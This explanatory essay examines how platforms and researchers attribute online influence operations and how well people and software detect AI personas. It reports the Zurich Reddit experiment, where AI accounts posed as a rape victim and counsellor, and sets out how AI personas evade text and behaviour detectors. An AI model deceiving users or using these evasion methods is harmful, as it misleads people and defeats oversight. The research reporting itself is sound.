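On October 26, 2022, the day before Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company gave six datasets to its Moderation Research Consortium, a group of outside researchers. The datasets contained the posts of six networks that had commented on the US midterm elections. Twitter's technical data suggested that three of the networks had ties to China and that the other three were in Iran.

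The Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that published more than 70 analyses of takedowns and influence operations between 2019 and 2024, examined the data with the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab. They published their results on November 1 in *Assessing Inauthentic Networks Commenting on the US Midterms* (DiResta, Cryst and colleagues, 2022).

| Network | Accounts | Tweets | Location suggested by Twitter's data | Main personas |
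|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10Votes | 5 | 5,832 | Iran | A progressive advocacy group and a Trump supporter |
| EvenPolitics | 37 | 109,410 | Iran | Liberal Americans |
| Follow Back Resistance | 16 | 24,579 | Iran and Israel | Liberal Americans |
| Florida Anti-Rubio | 3 | 396 | China | Left-leaning Floridians |
| #LeadFromWithin | 22 | 255,604 | China | Trump supporters |
| Pro-China | 1,872 | 310,043 | China (Hong Kong and Singapore) | Supporters of China's policies |

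A Republican who cited the Iranian accounts as proof that foreigners were posing as Democrats would have been right about those accounts, as would a Democrat who cited the China-linked accounts that repeated false claims about a stolen election.

The researchers found independent evidence supporting Twitter's judgment that the accounts were inauthentic. The three supposed Floridians used profile pictures that also appeared elsewhere online, including on Ukrainian dating sites. One of them asked local organizers how to join an abortion-rights rally, then apologized for having to miss it because of a business trip. The same network posted a message and image almost identical to those on a page that Facebook had removed. The researchers could not check the accounts' locations because they had no access to Twitter's technical data.

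Their main addition was a measure of how users responded. Of the 705,864 tweets, 592,333 (84%) received no likes, and authentic users dominated the conversations that the networks tried to join. The 84% figure probably makes the operators look less successful than they were, because a like on a retweet normally goes to the original tweet. An account that mostly retweets will therefore collect few likes even if many people see its posts. One account in the #LeadFromWithin network made more than 300 retweets a day.

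The total also combines networks that differed greatly. Follow Back Resistance and #LeadFromWithin had 38 accounts between them but received about 1.8 million likes. One account from each had more than 24,000 followers. They had joined groups of activists who follow one another and share each other's posts, so much of this attention probably came from people who already agreed with them.

Outside researchers also looked beyond Twitter and found some activity that Twitter's own data could not have shown. The 10Votes operators seemed to run a popular Reddit account, which apparently moderated a political forum. The account was still active after Twitter removed the network. On Twitter, several candidates thanked 10Votes for its support, and one shared its endorsement on Facebook.

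### A network linked to the US military

The pro-Western accounts that Twitter and Meta removed in 2022 show how much an attribution can depend on a platform. Both companies shared part of the activity with Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory. The accounts had promoted American interests and attacked US rivals, and some of the activity dated back to March 2012. CyberScoop counted dozens of Facebook and Instagram profiles, pages and groups and more than 150 Twitter accounts. The researchers considered it the most extensive covert pro-Western operation studied from open sources up to that time.

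In August 2022, outside analysts could say only that the accounts probably came from the United States and Britain. In November, Meta reported that its investigation had found links to "individuals associated with the US military", although the operators had tried to hide who they were. The outside analysis therefore confirmed the kind of activity but could not test the most important claim about its source, the link to the military.

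There are good reasons to believe Meta's claim that the accounts were linked to people connected with the US military. An American company had little to gain by making that accusation falsely, and the Washington Post reported in September 2022 that the Pentagon had ordered a review of its covert online operations after the takedowns. But Meta didn't claim that military commanders had approved the accounts, and it didn't publish the evidence for the link it did claim.

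### What survives when researchers buy fake engagement

Researchers can measure sensitivity directly if they know which accounts are fake. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research center in Latvia, therefore buys fake engagement and counts how much of it the platforms remove. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes its latest test, which ran from September to November 2025. The researchers created 28 accounts, published 126 non-political posts and bought likes, comments, shares, views and followers for them. They paid €252 and received about 100,000 of these from 30,011 accounts.

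| Platform | Fake accounts removed after five weeks | Fake engagement left after four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 70% |
| X | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% |
| Facebook | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 22% | 84% |
| TikTok | 4% | 68% or 83% |

The study gives both figures for TikTok without explaining the difference. Its summary also reports that X removed about half of the accounts, but X would have had to remove 82% for the seven platforms to average the reported 50.4%. That average was 13% in 2024, so enforcement had improved a great deal.

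Removing a fake account doesn't necessarily remove the engagement it produced. VKontakte, a Russian social network, deleted nearly all the fake accounts but left most of their engagement in place. A visitor to a post those accounts had liked would still have seen hundreds of likes and might have taken them for real support. A takedown report that counted only deleted accounts would have made VKontakte's enforcement look almost perfect.

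After five weeks, the researchers reported a sample of the remaining fake accounts, and no platform removed more than a quarter of those it was sent. X removed 2.5%. The accounts that were still there to report after five weeks were probably the hardest for its systems to detect, so this low rate is consistent with its 82%.

Only TikTok agreed to discuss the results. It told the researchers that it fought fake engagement aggressively and that its enforcement had improved. When they gave it a sample of the posts, it removed the fake activity from those but not from the others. The test partly confirmed the claimed improvement, but it also showed that TikTok's routine detection missed fake activity that the company could identify when someone pointed it out. X had published no enforcement figures for the period, so there was no claim to compare with the test.

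The test has limits as evidence about political campaigns. Cheap accounts that sell likes are probably easier to catch than a small group of carefully maintained personas. The researchers also treated slow delivery of the purchased engagement as a sign of good defenses, but an unreliable seller could cause the same delay. And since every account in the test was fake, the test can't measure how many real people a platform removes, so a platform that deleted half of its users at random would do fairly well.

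### What insiders reported

Takedown reports usually leave out when the company first knew about a network, but employees can reveal it. In September 2020, BuzzFeed News published parts of a memo by Sophie Zhang, a data scientist who had just left Facebook. She had found a campaign that used thousands of fake accounts and pages to make Honduras's president, Juan Orlando Hernández, look more popular. She wrote that Facebook's leaders took nine months to act. She also reported a harassment campaign by Azerbaijan's ruling party, which the company began to investigate about a year after she raised it.

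Facebook's July 2019 announcement supports the central part of her account of Honduras. The company said it had removed a network there and linked it to people who managed social media for the government. But readers of the announcement could not have known about the delay.

In 2021, The Guardian reported on documents from Zhang about India. Facebook had removed networks that supported politicians from the two largest parties. According to Zhang, it left another in place after staff learned that a member of parliament from the ruling party seemed to be directly involved. Facebook said it disagreed with her description of its priorities. Zhang mostly blamed haphazard management and a shortage of staff, not bad intent. But if a company hesitates when a powerful politician is involved, its published takedowns will make that politician's side look more honest than it is.

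In December 2022, The Intercept published Twitter emails from 2017 in which an official at US Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East, asked for special treatment for 52 Arabic-language accounts. Twitter gave them a tag that protected them from its spam filters. Some of the accounts later hid their connection to the military. Musk had given the reporter access to the emails, as he did with Taibbi, so other relevant emails may remain unpublished. But the published emails are direct evidence that Twitter protected accounts of a kind that it removed when other governments ran them.

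### X's 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts

On August 27, 2026, X announced that it had found a bot farm of about 200,000 "suspected Chinese inauthentic accounts". X said that 200 of them had posted in a way that "could manipulate a legitimate debate" about American AI and energy policy. The Washington Free Beacon's *Chinese Fake Accounts Push Anti-Data Center Drive* (2026) quotes most of the statement. The posts complained about electricity prices and strain on the grid, and some included AI-generated cartoons of data-center operators getting rich.

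X released this statement and some screenshots, but didn't name the accounts or publish a dataset that others could examine. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* notes that X gave no further information about the operators, their ties to China, how many people saw the posts, or what the rest of the accounts were doing. TechRadar nevertheless wrote in its headline that the accounts had posted to "thousands of followers".

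The missing information about the other 199,800 accounts matters because Chinese-language spam is common on X. DFRLab's *Spambots continue to suppress speech and enable harassment of the Chinese community* (2024) describes more than a thousand accounts that filled search results for city names with advertisements, many of them for gambling or sexual services. The researchers thought the true number was far higher. Only X could tell whether most of the bot farm was advertising of this kind. If it was, the figure of 200,000 is weak evidence of Chinese political influence.

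Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, checked part of the claim. X's screenshots showed an obscure hashtag, #capacityauction, which refers to auctions that help set the price of electricity. Linvill searched for it in a Clemson database that keeps posts from suspended X accounts and found 90 posts, all from January, as Stan reported in *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (2026). He identified at least 59 accounts whose posts had received no engagement. Each had posted two or three times before X suspended it.

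Linvill called the episode a "non-story" and told Business Insider, "No real humans saw these posts about data centers." His evidence doesn't quite support the claim that nobody saw them, because the 59 accounts are less than a third of the 200, he found them through a single hashtag, and people can see a post without liking it or replying. But X had the viewing figures for all 200 accounts and could have published them if they showed a larger audience. X's own announcement received 3.2 million views.

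Some outside evidence supports the link to China. At least two of X's example images had already appeared in OpenAI's June 2026 report, according to TechSpot's *X says China used hundreds of bot accounts to amplify fears* (2026). OpenAI had traced them to ChatGPT users who were probably in China, and it listed the same hashtag. The two reports therefore probably describe some of the same accounts and aren't evidence of two separate campaigns. Neither report establishes that the Chinese government sponsored the activity.

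Linvill confirmed that accounts like those in the screenshots existed and that X had suspended them. He also corrected the impression that they had recently been influencing Americans. He could not test the total of 200,000 or identify who was in charge.

### How each side used X's announcement

Politicians and investors who supported data centers treated the announcement as evidence about the whole opposition movement. Jared Moskowitz, a Democratic congressman, said that China and other adversaries were using American platforms to divide the country and that "it has been working". Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, quoted him and added "true". Shaun Maguire, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, wrote that "the negative sentiment started with China".

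Alabama Daily News put the claim in the context of the state's race for governor, where the Republican, Tommy Tuberville, had already blamed China for opposition to data centers. His Democratic opponent, Doug Jones, proposed a moratorium. The secret false-flag project had tried to help Jones in 2017.

X had claimed much less than Maguire. In its statement, it called the debate legitimate and didn't say that the posts had persuaded anyone. The timing also makes Maguire's version hard to defend. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) cites a University of Pennsylvania survey from early August in which 61% of Americans opposed new data centers in their area, up 12 percentage points since February and March. The posts that Linvill found date from January, before this rise, and drew no measurable response.

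Skeptics pointed to signs of genuine opposition to data centers. Jim Prosser, a communications consultant who used to work for Twitter, told Axios that if the governors of Texas and New York, a Republican and a Democrat, agreed on something, "it's probably not a Chinese psyop". Axios also mentioned the crowds at local council meetings. TechSpot observed that electricity prices had risen near data centers, which gave people a reason to complain regardless of any Chinese influence.

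These arguments show that most of the opposition is probably real, but they don't show that China stayed out of the debate, because it could have run a campaign that failed. In June, before X's announcement, Linvill had said of Chinese activity on the subject that "we haven't found much", as quoted in Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026), which is consistent with a small, unsuccessful operation. Sam Lyman of the Bitcoin Policy Institute, who supports data centers, took a similar position. He accused China of magnifying anger within "an otherwise organic opposition movement", although the posts found so far are weak evidence that it magnified anything.

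The accounts also shared real journalism. One of X's examples promoted an article from the Southern Maryland Chronicle, a local news site. Its publisher told the Free Beacon that he had no relationship with the accounts and had not paid for or authorized the promotion. An observer who treated everything the accounts shared as Chinese propaganda would have wrongly accused him.

X's owner, Musk, had an interest in the debate because his AI businesses depend on data centers. That interest is a reason to ask why X publicized these 200 accounts, seven months after their posts, and said nothing about the rest. A report on accounts that opposed data centers would omit any foreign accounts that supported them. Musk's interest is not evidence that X invented the accounts, and Linvill's search suggests that X did not.

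### Whether unequal suspensions show bias

If a platform suspends more people on one side, it may be biased, or more people on that side may have broken its rules. The best-known study of this question is *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, which Mosleh, Yang and colleagues published in Nature in 2024. In October 2020, they identified 9,000 politically active Twitter users, half of whom had shared a pro-Trump hashtag and half a pro-Biden one. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group.

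The Trump group had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites. Critics often object that fact-checkers lean left, but the difference remained when the researchers used ratings by politically balanced groups of ordinary people, and then by Republicans alone. It also appeared in seven other datasets, which covered 16 countries between 2016 and 2023. Mosleh and colleagues concluded that a neutral policy against misinformation would still lead to more suspensions of conservatives.

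This shows that unequal suspensions aren't enough to prove bias. It doesn't prove that Twitter was neutral, because the researchers didn't know why it had suspended each account. Assuming Twitter never suspended anyone by mistake, if it caught the same share of rule-breakers in both groups, Trump supporters must have broken its rules 4.4 times as often. If they broke the rules only twice as often, Twitter must have been about 2.2 times as likely to suspend a rule-breaker who supported Trump. Researchers can't distinguish these cases by looking at who shared low-quality news. Twitter didn't usually suspend people just for linking to an unreliable site, so sharing such links is only a rough guide to who broke a rule.

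A stronger objection is that the rules themselves may favor one side. During the study period, after the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, Twitter removed more than 70,000 accounts that it said mainly shared material about QAnon, a conspiracy theory popular among some Trump supporters. Even if Twitter applied that policy evenly, nearly everyone affected would have been on the right. The policy's fairness depends on whether Twitter would have acted as firmly against a left-wing movement it considered equally dangerous, which suspension data can't show.

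The researchers also found that Trump supporters had higher bot scores on average. If many of their accounts were automated, that would justify some of the suspensions. But nobody has shown that bot classifiers make mistakes at the same rate for both parties, so the bot scores are the weakest part of the explanation.

No platform has published an audit that could settle the question. Auditors would need a random sample of accounts from each side, including accounts that the platform left alone. Reviewers who couldn't see the accounts' politics would then use the platform's private data to judge whether each account had broken a rule. The auditors could compare the platform's false positive and false negative rates for each side.

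### Who can check the platforms now

American researchers have no general legal right to platform data. Senators proposed one in 2021, in the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, but Congress has not passed it. Access therefore depends on what each company offers. Meta replaced CrowdTangle with the Meta Content Library, which is open to approved academic and nonprofit researchers but not to most newsrooms. X charges for its data and forbids people to collect posts automatically without permission. In 2023, it sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, over how it gathered data for critical reports. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2024 and wrote that X was trying to punish the group for its speech.

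Linvill could check X's announcement only because Clemson had kept copies of posts that X later removed. A researcher without such an archive would have had nothing to compare the screenshots with.

On paper, the European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers stronger rights to data from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. One provision requires these platforms to let qualified researchers use data that is already public. Another lets researchers apply to a national regulator for private data, under detailed rules that took effect on October 29, 2025. The regulator checks the researchers' independence, funding and plans to protect the data. A platform can ask for changes to the request if it doesn't have the data or if sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets.

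In principle, a researcher could use this procedure to examine the technical evidence behind a takedown. But the project must concern risks to the EU, so a dispute about American data centers might not qualify. Platforms may also argue that login and device records would teach operators how to avoid detection. That concern is reasonable if the records would be published, but weaker if only a few vetted researchers would see them in a secure setting.

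Enforcement has begun with the simpler right to public data. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made access too difficult. In December 2025, it fined X €120 million for several violations, including hindering researchers' access to data. US officials described the fine as an attack on American companies and free speech. Later that month, the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States for allegedly pressing platforms to censor Americans. They included a former EU commissioner who had promoted the law and people who run groups that study or oppose online hate and disinformation.

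### The dispute over censorship

The American side of this conflict began with the Election Integrity Partnership, which the Stanford Internet Observatory started with other research groups in 2020. The partnership looked for false claims about voting and sometimes reported them to platforms. Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee, led by Jim Jordan, argued in a 2023 report that federal agencies had used the partnership to get around the First Amendment, which forbids the government to suppress lawful speech. They cited a 2020 email in which a participant wrote that the group had been set up at a federal agency's request. Stanford denied that the agency had created or directed it.

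The critics' best evidence concerns posts by real Americans. According to the partnership's own final report, platforms acted on 35% of the links it sent them, labeling 21% and removing 13%. Companies may find it harder to ignore a request from researchers in regular contact with federal officials than a complaint from an ordinary user. The people who wrote the posts usually did not know anyone had reported them and had no chance to reply.

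Defenders answer that the platforms left most of the links alone, which suggests that the platforms made their own decisions. They also argue that researchers have a right to tell a company when they think a post breaks its rules. DiResta, who helped run the partnership, responded to one accusation in September 2026. Sarah Rogers, a senior State Department official, had accused the department's former Global Engagement Center of "censorship-by-proxy" during the 2020 election. By DiResta's account, the center sent the partnership 15 relevant tips, 13 of which mentioned foreign state media. The researchers thought nine were worth passing to a platform, and none of the tips asked for a removal. DiResta is defending her own work, but she linked to the full documents so that readers could check.

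In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court voted six to three to reject a lawsuit over government contacts with platforms because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that those contacts caused them harm. It did not rule on whether officials had violated the First Amendment. People therefore go too far when they cite the decision as proof that no censorship took place, or an earlier ruling for the plaintiffs as proof that it did.

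The charge of censorship fits some of this research better than the rest. The partnership's reports to platforms could contribute to the removal of real people's speech. Stanford's researchers, however, studied the six midterm networks after Twitter had removed the accounts, and their analysis gave the public a way to question Twitter's decision. The observatory also helped expose accounts linked to the US military, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it simply served the government. But a mistaken analysis can do harm even after a takedown, as Hamilton 68 did when its data led journalists to treat real Americans as Russian bots.

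Both kinds of work declined together. Stanford cut back the observatory in 2024 after lawsuits and congressional investigations, and the Global Engagement Center closed at the end of that year. When X announced in 2026 that it had found a Chinese bot farm, Rogers praised the announcement as part of "a shift toward counterspeech and exposure". DiResta replied that Twitter and Stanford had exposed foreign networks in the same way for years. Twitter had also shared more data than X did, giving outside researchers every tweet from the six networks in 2022.

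## What experiments show about detecting AI personas

Some of the fake accounts that Twitter exposed before the 2022 midterms had careless flaws, such as profile pictures that also appeared on dating sites. ChatGPT came out four weeks after researchers published their analysis of those accounts. Operators can now run AI personas, accounts with a consistent invented identity and posts written by a language model. In experiments, people have been poor at recognizing them. Software that analyzes text detects AI writing very well in long documents but much less reliably in short posts. Accounts with a common goal still tend to behave alike, even when their posts are well written.

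### What a language model changes for an operator

People running influence campaigns used to choose between bots and paid staff. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the older bots as repetitive and poor at conversation, and human operators as more plausible but slow and expensive. A language model can reply in context, keep up an identity over time and give each account its own voice. Paul Brenner, who led an early experiment on AI personas, said operators could now create them much faster and at much lower cost, according to the University of Notre Dame's *AI Among Us*.

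AI personas weaken three older clues. Copied text becomes rarer because a model can word the same argument differently for every account. Language errors disappear because a foreign operator can post fluently in the local idiom. Thin profiles are easy to fill with a biography and everyday remarks. Other clues don't depend on wording, such as when accounts are active, whose posts they share, and the login and payment records that platforms hold.

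Operators can also send AI-written messages through real people's accounts, a practice Olejnik and colleagues call "cyborg propaganda". These accounts would pass any test of whether the owner is a real person.

### Thirty bots on Mastodon

*LLMs Among Us* (Radivojevic, Clark and Brenner, 2024) reports one of the first direct tests. The researchers set up a private server on Mastodon, a social network similar to Twitter. They wrote ten personas, several based on fake accounts from real operations, and ran each on GPT-4, Llama 2 and Claude 2, for a total of 30 bots. Students discussed world news with the bots in three rounds of four days each. After each round, they ticked the accounts they believed were bots. The researchers collected 36 survey forms from 26 people.

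Participants classified accounts correctly only 42% of the time, although they knew that bots were present. They labeled roughly 23% of the bots and 9% of the humans as bots, so they could tell the two apart to some extent (a d′ of about 0.6) but were very reluctant to call anyone a bot. This reluctance pushed their accuracy below the 50% expected from random guessing because most of the accounts they judged were bots (about 71%, as the other published results imply). Participants missed about 77% of the bots; the "false negative rate" of 55% that the researchers report is the share of all judgments in which someone missed a bot.

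The humans may have been unusually hard to recognize, because each had to play an invented character from the same instructions as a bot. The bots were also at a disadvantage because they couldn't remember earlier conversations. With only 26 participants, all the percentages are rough.

The persona affected detection more than the model did. One of the two least-detected personas was modeled on Jenna Abrams, a fictional American whom Russian operators invented years before these models existed. Participants said they looked for rigid structure, perfect grammar, odd analogies and too many emojis or hashtags. An operator can ask a newer model to avoid all of these, so the 2024 result is weak evidence of how well people would detect AI personas today.

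### Four months on r/changemyview

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI accounts on users of the Reddit forum r/changemyview, who hadn't agreed to take part. Users of the forum post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to replies they find persuasive. The researchers used 13 accounts, according to heise online's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit*, and posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. The accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, among others, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

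According to the researchers' own summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), models drafted 16 replies to each post, another model chose the best, and a researcher checked it for harmful content. Some replies were based only on the post. Others also used the poster's age, gender, location and politics, which a model had guessed from earlier posts. A third group came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas in the forum.

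| Source of the reply | Share that won a delta |
|---|---|
| AI, with personal details | 18% |
| AI, with the post only | 17% |
| AI, trained on successful comments | 9% |
| Human users | 3% |

These results cover 478 of the 1,061 posts, because the researchers excluded posts that were later deleted. The comparison also favors the AI, since each of its comments was chosen over 15 others, while the human average includes hurried replies.

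The researchers wrote that users "never raised concerns" that AI had written the comments. They didn't ask users to identify AI accounts, so some people may have been suspicious and said nothing. But Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said the company had detected many of the accounts, as quoted in Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*. Reddit could use account data that the forum's members couldn't see.

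### Newer tests of people

Later experiments suggest that people still often mistake AI-written conversations for human ones. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants tried to tell real Reddit conversations from AI-written ones. They failed to identify the human conversation in 39% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between two conversations. Many participants noticed that the AI conversations were too polite and formal and lacked slang and swearing. Longer conversations didn't make the task significantly easier.

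*Can Humans Tell?* (2026) used news text instead of conversations and collected 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people. Participants' ratings of whether a machine had written a text differed by only 0.04 standard deviations between human and AI texts. Small models that anyone can download did as well as GPT-4o. An operator therefore doesn't need a company's latest model, or an account with a company that keeps logs, to produce text that ordinary readers can't tell from human writing.

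### Detectors that read the text

Software has improved at detecting AI writing much faster than people have. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) simply asked language models whether a person or an AI had written a document, and who had come up with its ideas. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o identified who wrote the prose with 55% accuracy, and Claude Fable 5.2 with 94%. On a larger set, Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. Pangram, a commercial detector, did equally well.

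But the documents averaged 751 words, and a political reply may have only 20. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) explains that detectors' scores for human texts usually vary more when the texts are short. A threshold that wrongly flags 1% of long human texts can therefore wrongly flag a much larger share of short ones.

*Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) measured the effect of shortening texts to 50 words. The table adds the positive predictive value (PPV) each detector would have if AI had written 5% of the texts.

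| Detector | Text length | AI texts flagged | Human texts flagged | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 751 words on average | 97% | 0.01% | 99.8% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Longer texts | 72% | 1% | 79% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 50 words | 32% | 1% | 63% |
| RADAR | 50 words | 74% | 61% | 6% |

A RADAR flag on a 50-word post has a likelihood ratio of 1.2, so it is almost no evidence that AI wrote the post. A Fast-DetectGPT flag has a ratio of 32, but the detector misses two-thirds of AI posts. A third detector, Binoculars, was stable at all lengths. Two people who check the same reply with different tools could easily get opposite answers.

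Training a detector on social media posts makes short posts easier to classify, but they remain harder than long ones. The best classifier in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026) had an AUC (the chance that an AI post scores higher than a human one) about 7.5% higher on posts of more than 150 characters than on posts of 50. Platform made little difference, but posts from larger models were harder to detect than posts from smaller ones.

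An analyst who has an account's whole history can do better. Suppose the analyst runs Fast-DetectGPT on 20 posts of 50 words each and flags any account with at least three suspicious posts. If errors on different posts were independent, this rule would catch about 98% of AI accounts and wrongly flag about one human in 1,000. But the errors probably aren't independent. Detectors are known to wrongly flag the writing of non-native speakers, and someone whose style triggers one false flag is likely to trigger more.

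Operators can also make a model write more like a particular person or community. *CrisisFake* (2026) cites research in which training a model on human social media posts sharply reduced detection. Epoch AI, a research group, tested three commercial detectors on AI text that imitated an author's style. The Decoder reported that the detectors missed 1% to 5% of the imitations in fiction and 24% to 29% in scientific writing. Neither kind of text resembles a political reply, but the gap makes it risky to assume that a detector will be as accurate in a new setting.

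Even a perfect text detector would not show whether an account is fake. A voter who asks ChatGPT to tidy up her argument and posts the result under her own name is posting AI-written prose that expresses her own opinion. Desai and colleagues count such texts as human ideas in AI prose, and Claude Fable 5.2 correctly identified the prose as AI-written in 81% of them. Someone who took a correct identification as proof of a fake account would be wrong about this voter.

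Text may also reveal which company's model an operator used, and investigators could then ask that company to search its logs. Desai and colleagues found that three of the five models they tested correctly named the company for about 98% or more of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best model named the right company for only 35% of texts from eight other companies, and the three strongest attributed nearly all texts by Kimi K3, a Chinese model, to Claude. The texts were stories, news articles and op-eds, so the method may work less well on replies. It also can't identify a sponsor, since opposing parties can use the same model.

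### Detectors that look at behavior

In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) found 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT. The accounts posted stolen pictures, promoted suspicious websites, and replied to and retweeted one another. The text detectors of the time couldn't distinguish them from human accounts, but their coordination made them detectable.

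Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, used the same network to test a method that ignores what posts say. They turn an account's history into a string of symbols, with T for a post, r for a repost, p for a reply and dots for pauses. They split the string at long pauses, so that each piece covers one session. Then they count the symbols in each session and compare it with the next:

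distance = 1 − cos(v₁, v₂)

Here v₁ and v₂ are the lists of counts for the two sessions. The distance is 0 if the account divided its actions in the same proportions in both sessions and 1 if the sessions had no actions in common. The researchers also calculate this distance for the kinds of content in the posts, such as links, hashtags and images. A classifier then compares the spread of an account's distances with the spread for labeled accounts.

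The AI accounts changed their mix of actions about as much as humans did, but they changed the kinds of content they posted more than humans did. The table gives F1 scores for this method and three others. The second column gives the average score across 32 information operations from Twitter's data, most of which did not depend on language models.

| What the method looks for | ChatGPT network | Other operations |
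|---|---|---|
| Changes in behavior | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Reposts of the same posts | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Activity at the same times | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Use of the same hashtags | 0.34 | 0.56 |

Two simpler methods did almost perfectly on the ChatGPT network, but this may partly reflect how researchers assembled the data. The human accounts came from four collections dated 2017 to 2019, years before the network was active. If their posts also date from then, a method that compares posting times could separate the groups by year, much as the word "earthquake" separated bots from humans in an older benchmark. Measuring changes within each account is less exposed to this problem, so the 0.94 may be the more informative result.

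The test result is still optimistic because the classifier judged each account after seeing the correct labels of all the others, including 1,139 from the same network. An investigator who faces a new network has no such labels. Half of the accounts in the test were fake, and a classifier with an F1 of 0.94 in such a test wrongly flags roughly 6% of humans. If only 1% of accounts were fake, about six in seven of its flags would be wrong.

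### AI agents that know their teammates

The ChatGPT network was fairly crude. Newer systems can give each account a memory and let it decide what to do next. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) simulated a social network of 50 AI agents to see whether such accounts would coordinate without being told how. Ten were operators that had to promote a candidate and a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, half of them sympathetic to the campaign.

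In one version, the operators knew only their goal. In another, they also knew who their teammates were, and in a third, they regularly discussed strategy and agreed on a plan. The researchers ran each version three times. In the table, a similarity of 1 means identical.

| Measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Joint planning | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' reposts that went to other operators | 82% | 96% | 94% | n/a |
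| Similarity of the text they posted | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Similarity of what they reposted | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

Telling the agents who their teammates were had nearly as much effect on most measures as letting them plan together. An operator might therefore need to send few orders, leaving investigators fewer messages to find. But the agents left clear patterns on the network itself, where they boosted each other and their posts were much more alike than those of ordinary agents.

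The first column weakens the case for using these patterns as proof. Operators who didn't know their teammates still gave 82% of their reposts to one another, compared with 18% had they chosen accounts at random. They did so because they shared a goal, as a candidate's genuine supporters do. The ordinary agents included both sympathizers and opponents, so they would naturally resemble one another less. A fairer test would compare the ten operators with ten independent supporters of the same candidate. The operators also weren't trying to hide, and a real operator could give its accounts more varied personalities and tasks.

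### AI in operations that investigators caught

Much of the known use of AI in real operations is more mundane than a team of autonomous personas. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, reports that Iranian state propagandists used Claude to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns, and that a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used it to produce articles. The Russian operators OpenAI exposed in October 2026 mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior. The 686 accounts that Linvill and Warren found in 2024 are closer to the AI personas in the experiments, because they used language models to reply to real people about elections.

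Fluent text doesn't guarantee an audience. Linvill found no engagement with posts from at least 59 accounts in the supposed Chinese bot farm that X announced in 2026. DiResta considers it an open question whether AI-assisted campaigns influence public opinion.

However, known operations are the ones that somebody caught, and they may be clumsier than the rest. Suppose 80 operations are clumsy and 20 are careful, and investigators catch 60 of the clumsy ones and two of the careful ones. Then 97% of known operations are clumsy, compared with 80% of all operations.

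The Zurich experiment is a useful comparison because its researchers had always planned to reveal it. Its accounts earned more than 10,000 points of karma, Reddit's measure of reputation, in about four months, far more attention than the 59 accounts on X received. But users of r/changemyview ask for counterarguments and read them closely, so the same comments might have done much worse elsewhere.

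### Real people mistaken for AI

After the Zurich experiment became public, Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, worried about its effect on the forum. "Are people going to trust that they aren't engaging with bots?" she asked, as Retraction Watch reported. People who lose that trust might dismiss real opponents as AI.

Some suspicion is reasonable if AI personas are becoming more common, but it can lead people to mistake real users for bots. The Mastodon experiment gives a rough idea of how often this could happen. About 86% of the accounts that participants marked as bots were bots, but mainly because most of the accounts in the experiment were bots. If people made mistakes at the same rates in a discussion where 5% of accounts were AI personas, only about 12% of the accounts they called bots would be bots, and the rest would be real people.

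Repeated checking may also make people more suspicious. In *Can Humans Tell?*, accuracy fell after about 30 texts and participants increasingly answered "fake", which the researchers attributed to fatigue. Participants averaged only about two judgments each, so the pattern must come from a small group who judged many more. Someone who scrolls through hundreds of replies in an evening makes far more judgments than most participants did, though usually with less effort.

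Neither experiment compared people who had heard about AI personas with people who hadn't, so they can't show that awareness causes false accusations. They also didn't test whether people mainly misjudge political opponents, as political bot bias would suggest. Researchers could test both by warning a random half of participants about AI personas and then asking everyone to judge posts by real people from both parties. If the warning made participants more likely to mistake real opponents than real allies for AI personas, it would have widened the disagreement about which accounts are fake.

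## Whether fluent AI personas make attribution impossible in principle

In the experiments, people missed most AI personas, and software often failed on short posts. Better software might do better on short posts, but some researchers think no detector can solve the problem. Applied to political accounts, their argument assumes that a language model can write posts that match a real partisan's, and that attribution relies only on the posts. If both are true, no test can separate the persona from the partisan.

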